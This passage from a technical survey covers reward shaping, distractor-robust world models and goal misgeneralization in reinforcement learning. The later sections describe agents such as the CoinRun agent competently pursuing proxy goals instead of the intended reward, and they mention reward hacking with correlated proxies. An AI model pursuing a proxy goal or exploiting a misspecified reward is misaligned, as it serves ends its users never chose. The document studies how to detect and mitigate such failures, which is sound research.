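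For example, suppose the starting state in the two-ball scene has a potential of 0.5 and the states that end the episode have a potential of 0. For a user who accepts any ball, the returns become 0.229 for blue and −0.070 for red. The gap is still 0.299, whatever potentials the other states have. Shaping shifts the value of every policy by the same amount. As *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out, it therefore preserves the order of all policies, not just which one is best. This is useful because trained policies are rarely optimal.

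Hints of other kinds can change the best behaviour completely. In lecture slides on the theorem, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) uses the example of a bicycle that loses 1 point per step and gets 100 for reaching a goal. A designer adds 3 points for every step towards the goal. A step forward now gains 2 points and a step back loses 1, so the bicycle gains a point on every round trip and does best by never arriving. With a potential that rises by 3 per step towards the goal, a step back also loses the 3 points added by the step forward, so a round trip loses 2 points, as it did without the hint. Klassen also cites a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which a hint accidentally led the agent to ride around its starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

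When episodes can end, there is a further condition. The standard way to meet it is to set the potential to 0 in every state that ends an episode (Bahrpeyma, 2026, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*). The condition matters for the common goal-reaching reward of 0 at the goal and −1 everywhere else. With a discount factor of 0.9, this reward gives a return of −10 + 10 × 0.9ⁿ for reaching the right ball after n steps and −10 for never reaching it. Each return is 10 times the return under the original reward, minus 10, so the two rewards appear to be interchangeable.

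A penalty of 1 per step can change the task if touching the wrong ball ends the episode. For a user who wants only the red ball, going to the blue ball gives −1 in four states before the episode ends, for a return of −3.44. Going to the red ball gives −1 in eight states, for a return of −5.70, so the agent does better by touching the ball the user doesn't want. With a discount factor of 0.9, the penalty is equivalent to a potential of 10 in every state, since 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1, but the state that ends the episode at the blue ball should have a potential of 0.

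Ng and colleagues also proved that, if nothing is known about the environment, positive scaling and potential-based shaping are the only reward changes guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies. Any other change may be harmless in one scene but not in another. The user who values blue balls at 0.8 wants the agent to go to blue in the original scene. If the red ball is only 4 steps away, it is worth 0.656 against 0.583 for blue, so the agent should go to red. For a user with no preference, blue would still be best. Detecting a difference between two rewards therefore requires scenes where they favour different actions.

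A change in the physics can also reveal a difference between two rewards. Suppose a push sends a bowl to the left or right side of a table with equal probability. The first reward gives 1 for either side, and the second gives 2 for the left and 0 for the right. The expected reward for a push is 1 in both cases. If tilting the table makes the bowl go left 90% of the time, the expected reward stays at 1 under the first but rises to 1.8 under the second.

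*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves a general version of this for rewards that depend on the next state, as in the bowl example. For any such reward, there is another that gives every action the same expected reward under the training dynamics but can be chosen to give any expected rewards wherever the dynamics have changed. If the data can't distinguish the two, the learned reward may work well in training and be useless after a change in friction. The change doesn't alter what the user wants, but it can reveal that the robot had learned a different reward.

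### Two meanings of "task-relevant"

Peng and colleagues call a shift "task-relevant" whether it changes the reward or the route. The table applies the questions about the two balls to their 2D Navigation tests.

| Test | Their label | Does the reward function change? | Does the best route change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal turns yellow, and the user wants any goal | Irrelevant | No | No |
| The goal turns yellow, and the user wants the yellow goal | Relevant | Yes | No |
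| A new object appears beside the path | Irrelevant | No | No |
| A new object appears on the path | Relevant | No | Yes |
| The goal moves to another corner | Relevant | No | Yes |

So the label "relevant" covers one test that changes only the reward and two that change only the route. The last row assumes the goal's position is part of the state.

The wording of the requests adds to the confusion. In Peng and colleagues' example of an object that blocks the path, the user wants the agent to go to the goal and "ignore the red distractor". The agent should ignore the object as a possible goal, but not when planning a route. Freed and colleagues define distractors as features with no bearing on the task, so by their definition an object on the path isn't a distractor.

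A single label is reasonable for Peng and colleagues' own method. The method copies a demonstration of the task, changing an attribute such as the goal's colour to each of its other possible values while keeping the actions the same. This is safe only if the same actions would be right for all those values. They would be wrong if the user wanted a particular colour or if the change put an obstacle in the way, so in either case the method must leave the attribute unchanged.

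The label is less helpful for deciding how to repair a failed policy. If an object blocks the path, the trained reward still scores every attempt correctly, so the agent can learn the detour by practising with that reward in the new scene. But if the user would have been happy with the blue ball, practising with the trained reward only makes the agent better at reaching the red one.

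## Why do policies fail when only irrelevant details change?

Suppose a robot has learned to move a bowl in a kitchen with white walls, and someone paints the walls green. The user still wants the bowl moved the same way, and the same movements would achieve that. The robot may fail anyway, because its network computes each action from the whole camera image. If the walls were white in every training image, a network that relies on their color can do as well in training as one that ignores it.

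*JEPA-Bisim* (Toso, Shadunts and colleagues, 2026) reports a failure of this kind by DINO-WM in PointMaze, a simulated task in which a ball has to reach a given spot in a maze. DINO-WM is a *world model*, a network that predicts the results of actions so that a planner can compare action sequences before carrying one out. It succeeded in 80% of 50 trials with its usual background, but in only 48% with a strong colour gradient behind the maze, although the maze, the physics and the goals were the same.

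DINO-WM represents each image using features from DINOv2, a vision network pretrained on a large image collection. In PointMaze, the largest differences between images' features mostly reflected the background and layout. A background that barely changes between frames is also easy to predict, so a model can lower its prediction error by encoding it, even if planning doesn't need it.

### Models that reproduce the scenery

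Other world models, such as the Dreamer family, learn by reconstructing the camera image from a compact internal description, the *latent state*. Training penalizes errors anywhere in the image. Freed and colleagues point out that, in a driving scene, the model gains as much from reproducing the leaves on nearby trees as the traffic lights.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MInCo*, compared Dreamer's scores on simulated control tasks with plain backgrounds and with natural videos playing behind the robot. With the videos, the score fell from 746 to 100 for making a cheetah run and from 895 to 24 for making a one-legged hopper stand, but only from 902 to 588 for walking. The videos also played during training, so Dreamer never learned some of these tasks well.

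Sun and colleagues attribute the failure to a conflict between two terms in Dreamer's objective. One trains the latent state to contain as much of the current image as possible, while the other trains it to leave out whatever the model could not have predicted from the previous state and action. With a still background, the conflict does little harm because most changes in the image come from the robot's own actions. A video background keeps adding changes that those actions don't explain. On a walking task with video backgrounds, the two terms pushed the network in opposite directions more than half the time, both in Dreamer and in three related methods.

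### Varying the training images

The simplest remedy is *data augmentation*, which randomly crops, shifts or recolours the training images without changing the recorded actions and rewards. The network then has to produce consistent outputs for many versions of the same scene, which makes it less sensitive to those changes. RAD, a widely used version, adds only this step to ordinary reinforcement learning.

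Toso and colleagues tried a related technique, *domain randomisation*, by giving 40% of DINO-WM's training data random backgrounds. Success no longer fell under the two milder background changes. Under the strong gradient, which went beyond the randomised backgrounds, success still fell from 82% to 64%.

Augmentation is also limited because the designer's choice of distortions, not the reward, determines what the network learns to ignore. Random recolouring would teach a robot to ignore colour even when it should fetch the red ball, so Peng and colleagues ask the user before varying an attribute.

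### Matching the same state across environments

Han and colleagues took a different approach for policies that receive both the current scene and the goal as images. In their framework, the *goal-conditioned block Markov decision process*, each image depends on a state s, which matters for control, and an environmental factor b, such as the background. The factor may change over time, but it never affects how the state changes. They also assume that each image can come from only one state.

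An encoder φ, the part of the network that turns images into latent states, has *perfect alignment* if, for any environments e and e′,

φ(image of s in e) = φ(image of s′ in e′) exactly when s = s′.

So the encoder must give two pictures the same code if and only if they show the same state. The matching pictures needed to train it come from recording a sequence of actions in one environment and replaying it in the others. Because the physics is nearly deterministic, the arm should be in nearly the same state after the same number of steps in each environment, whatever the table looks like.

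One training term pulls the codes of these matched images together. An encoder could satisfy that term alone by giving every image the same code, so a second term pushes the codes of randomly chosen images apart. Replayed sequences made up only about 15% of the data.

Han and colleagues trained a simulated arm in three environments with still backgrounds and tested it in new ones, some with videos playing. The arm had to reach, open a door, push a puck and pick up an object. On the door task, the average error in the door's angle was 0.194 for Skew-Fit, the algorithm they built on, and 0.106 with alignment. Skew-Fit trained directly on a single environment had an error of 0.057. Across the four tasks, alignment closed between 53% and 64% of the gap between the two versions of Skew-Fit. Adding RAD to Skew-Fit helped little and slightly increased the error on the picking task.

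Two earlier methods based on bisimulation, DBC and MISA, did worse than plain Skew-Fit on all four tasks, even though they received the true distance to the goal as their reward. Han and colleagues suspect that the many goals caused this. Bisimulation depends on the reward, so each goal calls for a different grouping. An aligned encoder keeps all of s, so it can serve any goal defined in terms of s.

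The test environments also varied the appearance of objects, so appearance is part of b. An encoder with perfect alignment across these environments gives the same code to a red puck and a blue puck in the same place. The experiment required this, but the resulting policy could not serve a user who cared about colour.

### VIBES: keeping what predicts the reward

VIBES, a method from Freed and colleagues, uses the reward to determine what information the latent state keeps. It replaces the part of Dreamer that learns the world model. Like Dreamer, it then trains the policy on sequences generated by the model.

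An encoder turns the images and actions so far into a latent state z. Three other networks train alongside it:

- a reward model, which predicts the reward r from z and the current action a
- a dynamics model, which predicts the next latent state from z and a
- an *adversary*, which also predicts the next latent state but has access to all the earlier images o.

Training maximises the expected sum over time of

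log [ p(zₜ | zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) / q(zₜ | full history) ] + log p(rₜ | zₜ, aₜ),

where p stands for the dynamics and reward models and q for the adversary.

The last term measures *reward sufficiency*, which is high when the latent state contains enough information to predict the current reward. That isn't enough for good decisions. A car approaching a junction gets the same reward at that moment whether the light is red or green, because the colour affects the reward only once the car crosses. The encoder could therefore leave out the colour and still predict the current reward perfectly.

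The first term, *dynamics sufficiency*, closes this gap. At the junction, the latent state has to include the colour because the reward now depends on it. If the latent state one step earlier left it out, the dynamics model can't predict it reliably, but the adversary can because it has access to the earlier images. The adversary's better predictions lower the objective, so training pushes the encoder to include the colour earlier. When the latent state holds everything useful from the history and the dynamics model is accurate, the adversary has no advantage and the term reaches its maximum of zero.

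Neither term penalises surplus information, so an encoder that stored every image in full could also satisfy both. Limiting what the latent state can hold pushes the encoder to discard scenery. The state consists of 50 numbers, and the encoder scales their mean to a fixed length and adds a fixed amount of noise, so fine distinctions are lost. Freed and colleagues prove that a perfect solution to their objective would group histories by bisimulation. However, the noise makes a perfect solution unattainable, and they have only experimental evidence that the limit removes the right things.

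#### Moving backgrounds

The main experiments used the Distracting Control Suite, a set of simulated control tasks in which videos play behind the robot, its body changes colour and the camera moves. Freed and colleagues used the easy setting, with four background videos for training and four others for testing, so the agents had already trained with this kind of distraction, though not with the test videos. The table gives average returns, out of a maximum of about 1,000, for VIBES, two altered versions of it and seven of the ten rival methods.

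| Method | What shapes the latent state | Six tasks | Reacher-easy | Walker-walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIBES | Reward and dynamics | 701 | 930 | 574 |
| VIBES without the adversary | Reward and dynamics | 606 | 925 | 556 |
| HRSSM | Masked images and bisimulation | 599 | 598 | 611 |
| CoRe | Predictability over time | 586 | 340 | 744 |
| VIBES with reconstruction | Whole image and reward | 417 | 360 | 639 |
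| CURL | Matching crops of one image | 391 | 253 | 678 |
| DreamerV3 | Whole image and reward | 277 | 332 | 547 |
| SAC with RAD | Augmentation | 270 | 173 | 249 |
| SAR | Response to sequences of actions | 173 | 108 | 36 |
| DBC | Bisimulation distances | 68 | 89 | 29 |

VIBES scored highest on average and on four of the six tasks. CoRe and CURL did significantly better on the walking task, where even the version of VIBES that reconstructed images scored higher than VIBES itself. Freed and colleagues leave open why reconstruction sometimes remains competitive.

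#### Still backgrounds

In Realistic ManiSkill, a simulated arm lifts a cube or turns a tap in front of one of 88 real indoor scenes, which stays still during an episode. VIBES scored 562 on the cube task, compared with 607 for DreamerV3, and 757 on the tap task, compared with 851. Neither difference was statistically significant. VIBES had 3.3 million learned parameters, and DreamerV3 had 10.5 million. Training and testing used the same 88 scenes, so these scores don't measure performance in unfamiliar rooms.

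For each image of the cube task, Freed and colleagues also found the five images from other episodes with the most similar latent states. In DreamerV3, 40.9% of these neighbours had the same background as the original image, compared with 8.0% in VIBES and about 1.1% expected for an encoder that ignored the background entirely. VIBES had therefore discarded most of the background information, while DreamerV3, which was three times the size, kept it and still did the task well.

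### Bisimulation without a reward

Toso and colleagues' method, JEPA-Bisim, adds a small encoder on top of DINO-WM's image descriptions. The encoder is trained to make the distance between two latent states match the distance between their predicted next states. Changing the background from grey to green doesn't affect how the ball rolls, so the two scenes should have similar latent states. The new latent state is more than ten times smaller than DINO-WM's.

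The table converts their PointMaze results to success rates. The moving distractors were coloured dots that travelled through the maze without touching the ball.

| Test condition | DINO-WM | DINO-WM with randomised backgrounds | JEPA-Bisim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training background | 80% | 82% | 78% |
| Slight change | 72% | 82% | 80% |
| Colour gradient | 60% | 82% | 76% |
| Large colour change | 56% | 68% | 86% |
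| Large colour gradient | 48% | 64% | 78% |
| Moving distractors | 78% | 82% | 82% |

Each condition had 50 trials, so a difference of two percentage points is a single trial. The advantage under large background changes is clear, but the moving dots barely affected any of the models, so they are weak evidence about robustness to distractors. PushT, a harder task in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position, was more informative. Moving distractors there cut DINO-WM's success rate by 75% and JEPA-Bisim's by 17%. Toso and colleagues had trained both models on only 1,000 samples, and without distractors JEPA-Bisim succeeded 36% of the time, compared with 48% for DINO-WM.

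Standard bisimulation also compares rewards, but Toso and colleagues dropped that part so that one model could serve goals that users choose later. They acknowledge that the reward comparison separates states that evolve alike but differ in reward. Dropping it does little harm in PointMaze, where the goal is an image of the ball in another place, because the ball's position affects what happens next. A ball's colour doesn't, so nothing in the objective makes the model preserve it.

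### The goal as something the robot cannot control

Many methods for ignoring distractors assume that a robot should attend only to what its actions can change. This excludes videos and passing clouds, but it can also exclude the goal if the robot's actions can't change it.

In Reacher-easy, a task in the Distracting Control Suite, a simple arm must reach a randomly placed target that its actions don't move. VIBES scored 930 with its adversary and 925 without it, while the best of the ten competing methods scored 598. Freed and colleagues hypothesise that many existing methods emphasise the parts of the scene that actions influence and under-represent the target, even though it determines the reward.

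They don't specify which methods they mean. The explanation fits SAR best, since its latent state is built around the effects of actions, and it scored 108. It would also apply to Denoised MDP, which keeps only features that are both controllable and relevant to the reward, but it was not part of this comparison. The explanation fits DreamerV3 less well, because reconstructing the image and predicting the reward both favour keeping the target. For DreamerV3, it seems at least as likely that the video competed with the target for limited capacity. DBC did badly on every task, so its score of 89 needs no special explanation. Freed and colleagues don't report checking whether the rivals' latent states contained the target, which would have tested the hypothesis directly.

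This danger exists whether or not it explains these scores. In *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021) studied *inverse dynamics*, a common training objective in which a network predicts the action that led from one state to the next. For an arm, the joint angles alone are enough to predict the action, without any information about the target. They proved that a representation can be optimal for this objective and still lack information that the best policy needs, even with ideal data and perfectly accurate models.

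They also proved that adding a prediction of the immediate reward doesn't fix the problem, for the same reason that it doesn't help the car approaching the junction. A representation that predicts the next state as well as possible is sufficient for every reward function, but it also keeps any predictable scenery.

*Learning Action-based Representations Using Invariance* (2024) acknowledges that its own method would leave out a goal that is part of the state. To address this, it lets the representation change while the agent learns the task from reward. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Isolated Imaginations* (2023) separates what responds to actions from what doesn't. The designer can then treat what doesn't respond as noise or include it when predicting the reward.

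A policy that cannot detect the goal has to behave the same way for every goal. Beukman, Jarvis and colleagues (2023) showed in *Dynamics Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Context-Aware Policies* that the resulting loss in return depends on where the possible target areas lie. If the areas overlap, the policy can head for the overlap and lose little. If they are far apart, it has to visit them one after another, and its return can be arbitrarily worse than that of a policy that can detect the goal.

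Some features that an agent cannot control still determine what it can do. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach, 2026) gives the example of a door that is open or locked by chance. An open door gives the agent more places to go, so the paper's method, which uses no reward, distinguishes the two cases. The method treats two positions in a maze that differ only in wall colour as equivalent, which would be a mistake if the user had asked for the room with red walls.

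### Supplying the goal separately

*CF-JEPA* (Byrd, Wright and Ha, 2026) splits the latent state into a controllable part of 128 numbers and an uncontrollable part of 64, so that the planner uses only the controllable part. Training requires a network to recover the robot's action from changes in the controllable numbers, and penalises the uncontrollable ones if they reveal the action.

The planner still has the goal, because the user supplies it as a separate image of the desired outcome. The program encodes that image too, and the planner searches for actions that bring the controllable part of the current scene closer to the controllable part of the goal image. In this version of Reacher, the goal image shows the arm in the desired pose, and the controllable part describes the arm's pose.

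The distractors were coloured rectangles sliding along the edges of the image. With two of them, CF-JEPA succeeded on Reacher 48% of the time, compared with 7% for LeWM, the model it builds on, and 10% for the model from *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026), which uses inverse dynamics without dividing the latent state. In exchange for this robustness, CF-JEPA did worse without distractors, succeeding 61% of the time compared with LeWM's 86%. On PushT with 64 rectangles, CF-JEPA succeeded 57% of the time and the undivided model 27%.

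Byrd and colleagues found that one of their four tasks, moving a cube, did not test perception of the robot. The planner succeeded just as often when they turned the camera so that the robot was out of view, because it needed only the goal image. They then added a task that required seeing the arm's position. On that task, CF-JEPA reached the goal to within 2 cm in 35% of trials, compared with 22% for the undivided model.

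Byrd and colleagues trained all the models with distractors present, so these results are more about learning with distractors than about a shift at test time. Their method also assumes that the uncontrollable part of a scene never affects the controllable part. They acknowledge that a person working next to the robot would break this assumption.

### What the policy can afford to ignore

A robot that ignores the right details can work in front of walls it has never seen without retraining, and it can use a smaller model. But in every method here, something must determine in advance which details to ignore. For example, a robot may have trained with balls of several colours and now have a user who wants only the red one. The answers below for this case follow from the training objectives; none of the papers tested it.

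| Method | What settles which features to ignore | Does the policy keep the ball's colour? |
|---|---|---|
| Random recolouring | The designer's choice of distortions | No |
| Alignment across environments | Differences between matched training scenes | Not if the colour differed between them |
| VIBES | The trained reward | Only if that reward depended on colour |
| JEPA-Bisim | Effects on what happens next | Nothing requires it to |
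| CF-JEPA | Effects of the robot's actions | Nothing requires it to, even with a red ball in the goal image |

VIBES is the only one of the five that takes the reward into account, but it uses the trained reward, so training tends to make the encoder drop colour if balls of any colour were rewarded. Freed and colleagues acknowledge that the representation has to be relearned when the reward changes. They contrast VIBES with large world models such as DreamerV4, which learn from unlabelled video without a particular task but need far more data and parameters.

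## What happens when the policy has learned the wrong goal?

A robot that can't cope with green walls has lost some of its competence, but a policy can also stay competent in a new scene and use its skills for the wrong task. In the cases below, the reward used in training is exactly what the user wants, and it would give the new behaviour a low score. But in the training scenes, pursuing some other goal led to nearly the same behaviour, so the policy could do well without learning the right one. That other goal is a *proxy goal*, and researchers call the resulting failure *goal misgeneralization*.

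### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this failure. Most of them used modified versions of Procgen, a set of arcade-style games that generate new levels automatically. In one game, CoinRun, the agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin.

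During training, the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall, so moving right and getting the coin earned the same reward. The researchers then moved the coin to random places the agent could reach. The agent generally ignored it and continued to the end of the level, still handling the obstacles competently.

Randomizing the coin's position in just 2% of the training levels made the agent go for the coin far more reliably, and randomizing it in more levels helped further.

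In a maze game, a mouse trained with cheese in the upper right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. When the cheese was placed at different spots in a region around the corner during training, the mouse still relied on location until the region was quite large.

The failure in Keys and Chests is less obvious because the proxy is a useful step towards the real goal. The agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so picking up every key was a good strategy. In the test levels, which had twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. It occasionally spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

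In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. This is goal misgeneralization only if the designer wanted the agent to reach lines, and no one could tell from the training reward whether that was the intended goal.

Agents do not always prefer colour to shape, however. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 maze agents to reach objects with a particular colour and shape. Most of the agents trained on two goals in succession. They then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, including some with new colours and shapes. Shape usually influenced which objects the agents pursued more than colour did.

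Brown and Young gave each object a single score for each agent. In about 90% of held-out pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. After training on a second goal, agents were still drawn to features of the first. If the two goals shared a feature, that feature gained influence, and the new goal's other feature gained less than it would have without the overlap. So the last reward an agent trained on is not enough to predict which proxy it will follow. Brown and Young trained each agent only once, with one type of network and one algorithm, so the preference for shape may not hold in other setups.

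### Telling a wrong goal from lost competence

Suppose a policy has learned to solve a maze whose start and goal never move. If it has memorised a sequence of moves, it will get stuck when the start changes. If it has learned to navigate to the original goal square, it will get there from any start, but it will still go there after the goal moves. Either failure produces a low score, so the score alone doesn't show which one occurred.

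Langosco and colleagues therefore define goal misgeneralization by two conditions: the test reward is low, and the policy behaves more like a goal-directed agent than an arbitrary policy. To check the second condition in a small grid world, they compared how likely each path would be for an agent heading to some square and under a mixture of arbitrary policies. They calculated a 99.99% probability that the policy that went to the old goal was goal-directed, and about 7% for the one that had memorised its moves. They acknowledge that this calculation quickly becomes infeasible in larger environments. In practice, researchers usually measure how well the policy does on a proxy goal they suspect it has learned.

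The right fix depends on whether the policy lacks skill or has learned the wrong goal. Training a robot to cope with unfamiliar walls makes it better at navigating, but if it has learned the wrong goal, it will reach the wrong place more reliably.

It can also be hard to tell which wrong goal a policy has learned. The CoinRun agent had an *actor*, which chooses actions, and a *critic*, which predicts the return and guides the actor's training. The critic predicted high returns near the end wall, whether or not the coin was there. When the researchers made the wall permeable, an actor seeking those high predicted returns would have stopped at the wall, but the agent went straight through in all 114 cases where it reached it. The actor's behaviour fits the goal "move right" rather than the "touch the wall" goal suggested by the critic's predictions, so anyone relying on the critic would have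 mispredicted what the agent did.

### How a policy can pass training with the wrong goal

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) worked out when a policy can still have the wrong goal after training. They describe the environment as a collection of *levels*, such as mazes with different walls and cheese positions. In each level θ, a policy π has an expected return V(π; θ) under the intended reward.

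A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended one. For example, if the cheese is in the corner, the shortest path to the corner is also the shortest path to the cheese, so training on this level never penalizes a mouse for heading to the corner.

A level is *C-distinguishing* if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best possible return on the intended goal. For example, a mouse whose proxy goal is to reach the corner can go there and stay, earning no intended reward when the cheese is elsewhere.

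In a *proxy-distinguishing distribution shift*, the share of levels that are C-distinguishing rises from α in training to β after deployment. The remaining levels are non-distinguishing both before and after the shift. The shift is worrying when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1.

Reinforcement learning normally aims for the *maximum expected value*, meaning the highest average return over the training levels. Real training only gets close to it, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues allow any policy within a tolerance ε of the best average. For returns between 0 and 1, their first theorem states:

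If α ≤ ε, some policy comes within ε of the best training average but, after deployment, is optimal for the proxy goal and falls more than βC short of the best intended return there.

The proof constructs such a policy by making it follow the proxy goal in every level. Where there are several ways to do so, the policy takes one whose cost exceeds C.

1. In the non-distinguishing levels, the policy loses nothing.
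2. In the distinguishing levels, it can lose at most 1, because returns lie between 0 and 1. These levels make up a share α of training, so the average loss is at most α, which is within the tolerance.
3. After deployment, it loses more than C in a share β of the levels, so its average loss is more than βC.

Suppose α is 0.01 and the tolerance is 0.02. The proxy-following policy loses at most 0.01 on average in training, which is within the tolerance, so it counts as near-optimal. If 90% of the deployment levels are distinguishing and the policy loses more than 0.5 in each, its average loss in deployment is more than 0.45.

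More precise training can help. A policy that loses 0.8 in every distinguishing level has an average training loss of 0.008, so a tolerance below 0.008 would rule it out. But if α is 0, even perfect optimisation may not be enough. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a related result for two goals that have the same optimal policies in every training situation. If the goals conflict badly in a new situation, training may produce a capable agent that pursues the wrong one there.

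Both results show that goal misgeneralization is possible, not that it is likely. The goal the policy learns also depends on which features the network learns most easily.

### Training against the worst case

The proxy-following policy survives because averaging hides its mistakes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore consider an objective based on *regret*, the return of the best policy in a level minus the return that the policy actually gets:

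G(π; θ) = max over π′ of V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ).

*Minimax expected regret* chooses the policy whose largest regret across all levels is smallest. We can view this as a game in which an adversary picks the levels where the policy could improve most, and the policy trains on them.

In the example with α = 0.01, the proxy-following policy has an average regret of at most 0.01 over the training levels. But its regret in a distinguishing level is more than 0.5. The adversary doesn't have to follow the training distribution, so it can pick that level every time, however rare it was in training. With a tolerance of 0.02, the policy therefore no longer qualifies.

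The second theorem generalises this. Any policy within ε of the minimax optimum is also within ε of the best intended return after deployment, whatever the shift. A policy that can observe the whole level could act optimally in each one, so the smallest achievable worst-case regret is 0. A policy within ε of that minimum therefore has a regret of at most ε in every level, and so on average over any mixture of levels.

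The guarantee weakens if the policy can't observe everything that matters. Some regret is then unavoidable, as with the two users who both said "go to the ball". The adversary may concentrate on levels where this regret is large, leaving the policy little pressure to improve on other levels.

Training on the levels with the lowest returns can favor levels where no policy could do well. When the researchers tried this in mazes where a mouse looks for cheese, those with unreachable cheese made up around 80% of the adversary's collection in most runs, compared with about 18% of the ordinary training mazes, and the mouse learned almost nothing. Choosing levels by regret avoids this problem because regret is zero in an impossible maze.

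### Three grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the theory in three grid worlds based on the earlier games. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and then tested the policies on distinguishing levels.

The standard method was domain randomisation, which here means training on levels drawn at random from the fixed mixture. The table's last column gives the approximate share of distinguishing levels this method needed to avoid goal misgeneralization.

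| Grid world | Proxy goal | Non-distinguishing levels | Distinguishing levels | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Go to the top left corner | Cheese in that corner | Cheese anywhere | 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Go to the dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish placed separately | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Collect keys as well as open chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | 10% |

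The labels are approximate, especially for Keys and Chests, where the best route depends on the layout. Below these shares, the policies still did well on ordinary levels and scored highly on the proxy goal in distinguishing levels, so they had not simply lost their competence.

The thresholds depend on the policy's input and the length of training. In Cheese on a Dish, the input gave the dish's position six times and the cheese's only once, to make the dish easier to learn. When the input gave each position once, domain randomisation was fairly robust even at low shares of distinguishing levels. With 0.1% distinguishing levels, the problem gradually disappeared after 200 million steps. At lower shares, domain randomisation still did worse after 1.5 billion steps than most of the regret-based methods did after 200 million.

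#### Choosing levels by regret

The regret-based methods belong to *unsupervised environment design*, in which a program keeps adjusting the training levels to suit the current policy. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) explains that if the program and the policy reach an equilibrium in the regret game, the policy can solve every solvable level, under certain conditions on the reward.

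Abdel Sadek and colleagues used two such methods. Robust prioritised level replay samples levels from the training mixture, estimates the policy's regret in each, keeps the 4,096 with the highest estimates and trains the policy only on those. ACCEL also makes small random edits to the levels it trains on, such as moving a wall, and keeps the edited levels that produce high regret. One rare distinguishing level can then produce many similar ones.

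In Cheese in the Corner, all the regret-based methods worked with 1% distinguishing levels, and some worked with fewer. ACCEL did best when it could calculate the best possible return exactly. That version worked in all three grid worlds at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels, down to 1 in 100,000. When training included no distinguishing levels, it failed unless its edits could create them, for example by moving the cheese out of the corner.

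Training took about 80 minutes instead of 40 in the two cheese environments because the program had to try out levels before choosing them. In some runs, the policies still failed for particular cheese positions.

#### When the regret estimate is wrong

The best possible return in a level is usually unknown, so in practice these methods take the highest return the policy has ever achieved there and subtract its current average. This works if the policy occasionally succeeds by luck.

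In Keys and Chests, the policy seldom stumbles on a good sequence, because a level with ten keys and three chests offers few chances to do so. If the policy has never done better on a level than it does now, its estimated regret is close to zero, however much better an ideal policy would do, so the program discards the levels that the policy needs.

With these estimates, ACCEL did worse in Keys and Chests than both domain randomisation and the simpler replay method. It apparently did worse than replay because it could alter levels more freely, so the bad estimates misdirected it more. ACCEL worked again when the researchers calculated the best return by checking 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and chests. In the theory, if the adversary falls short of the worst case by at most η, the policy's possible loss after deployment rises from ε to ε + η. In Keys and Chests, however, η can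 be large without anyone knowing.

### What the guarantee takes for granted

Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the policy can train on the distinguishing levels that the program finds. This is reasonable in a simulator that can place cheese anywhere, but harder to justify for a robot whose designers never thought to include a blue bowl.

They also assume that the reward is correct in those levels. If the user wants a red ball but the training reward accepts any ball, the adversary searches for scenes in which the policy fails to reach any ball. The guarantee therefore applies when a policy has learned the wrong goal from a correct reward, but not when the reward itself is wrong.

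*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) suggests, as future work, applying the same idea to uncertainty about the reward. The policy would minimise its worst-case regret over the possible strengths of the correlation between the available reward and the true one.

### Asking for help

Even without a distinguishing level before deployment, a policy might avoid the mistake by asking an expert when it meets something unfamiliar. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tried this in CoinRun. They trained one agent with the coin at the end of the level and an expert with the coin in random places. On 1,000 test levels, the first agent could ask the expert which action to take next.

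The first rules tested had the agent ask for help when its choice of action was uncertain, for example when no action had a high probability. Even rare requests improved the results. But the agent mostly asked after it had reached the right-hand wall, and hardly ever when it came across the coin.

An anomaly detector, which measures how much an input differs from those seen in training, did better with the agent's internal features than with the raw image, perhaps because the coin covers very few pixels. But asking the expert for help at random moments worked about as well as the best detector and clearly better than the uncertainty rules. Random requests at least bring in the expert before the agent has passed the coin.

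To find out what better timing could achieve, Trinh and colleagues trained two controllers on the test levels to decide when to ask. Training on the test levels would be impossible in most real uses, but both controllers did far better than every other method. The one that received the raw image asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The one that received the agent's internal features asked on 6.1% of steps when the coin was visible and 13.4% when it wasn't, and tended to ask near ledges, where the coin often lay.

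They conclude that the agent's features probably don't represent the coin. The critic's lack of response to the coin in the earlier CoinRun experiments also suggests this. However, Langosco and colleagues found that their agent missed the coin less often than it would have if the coin had been invisible, so the features may still contain some information about it. Training a classifier to detect the coin from the internal features would be a more direct test. If the features don't represent the coin, no rule that relies on them can use the coin to decide when the agent should ask for help.

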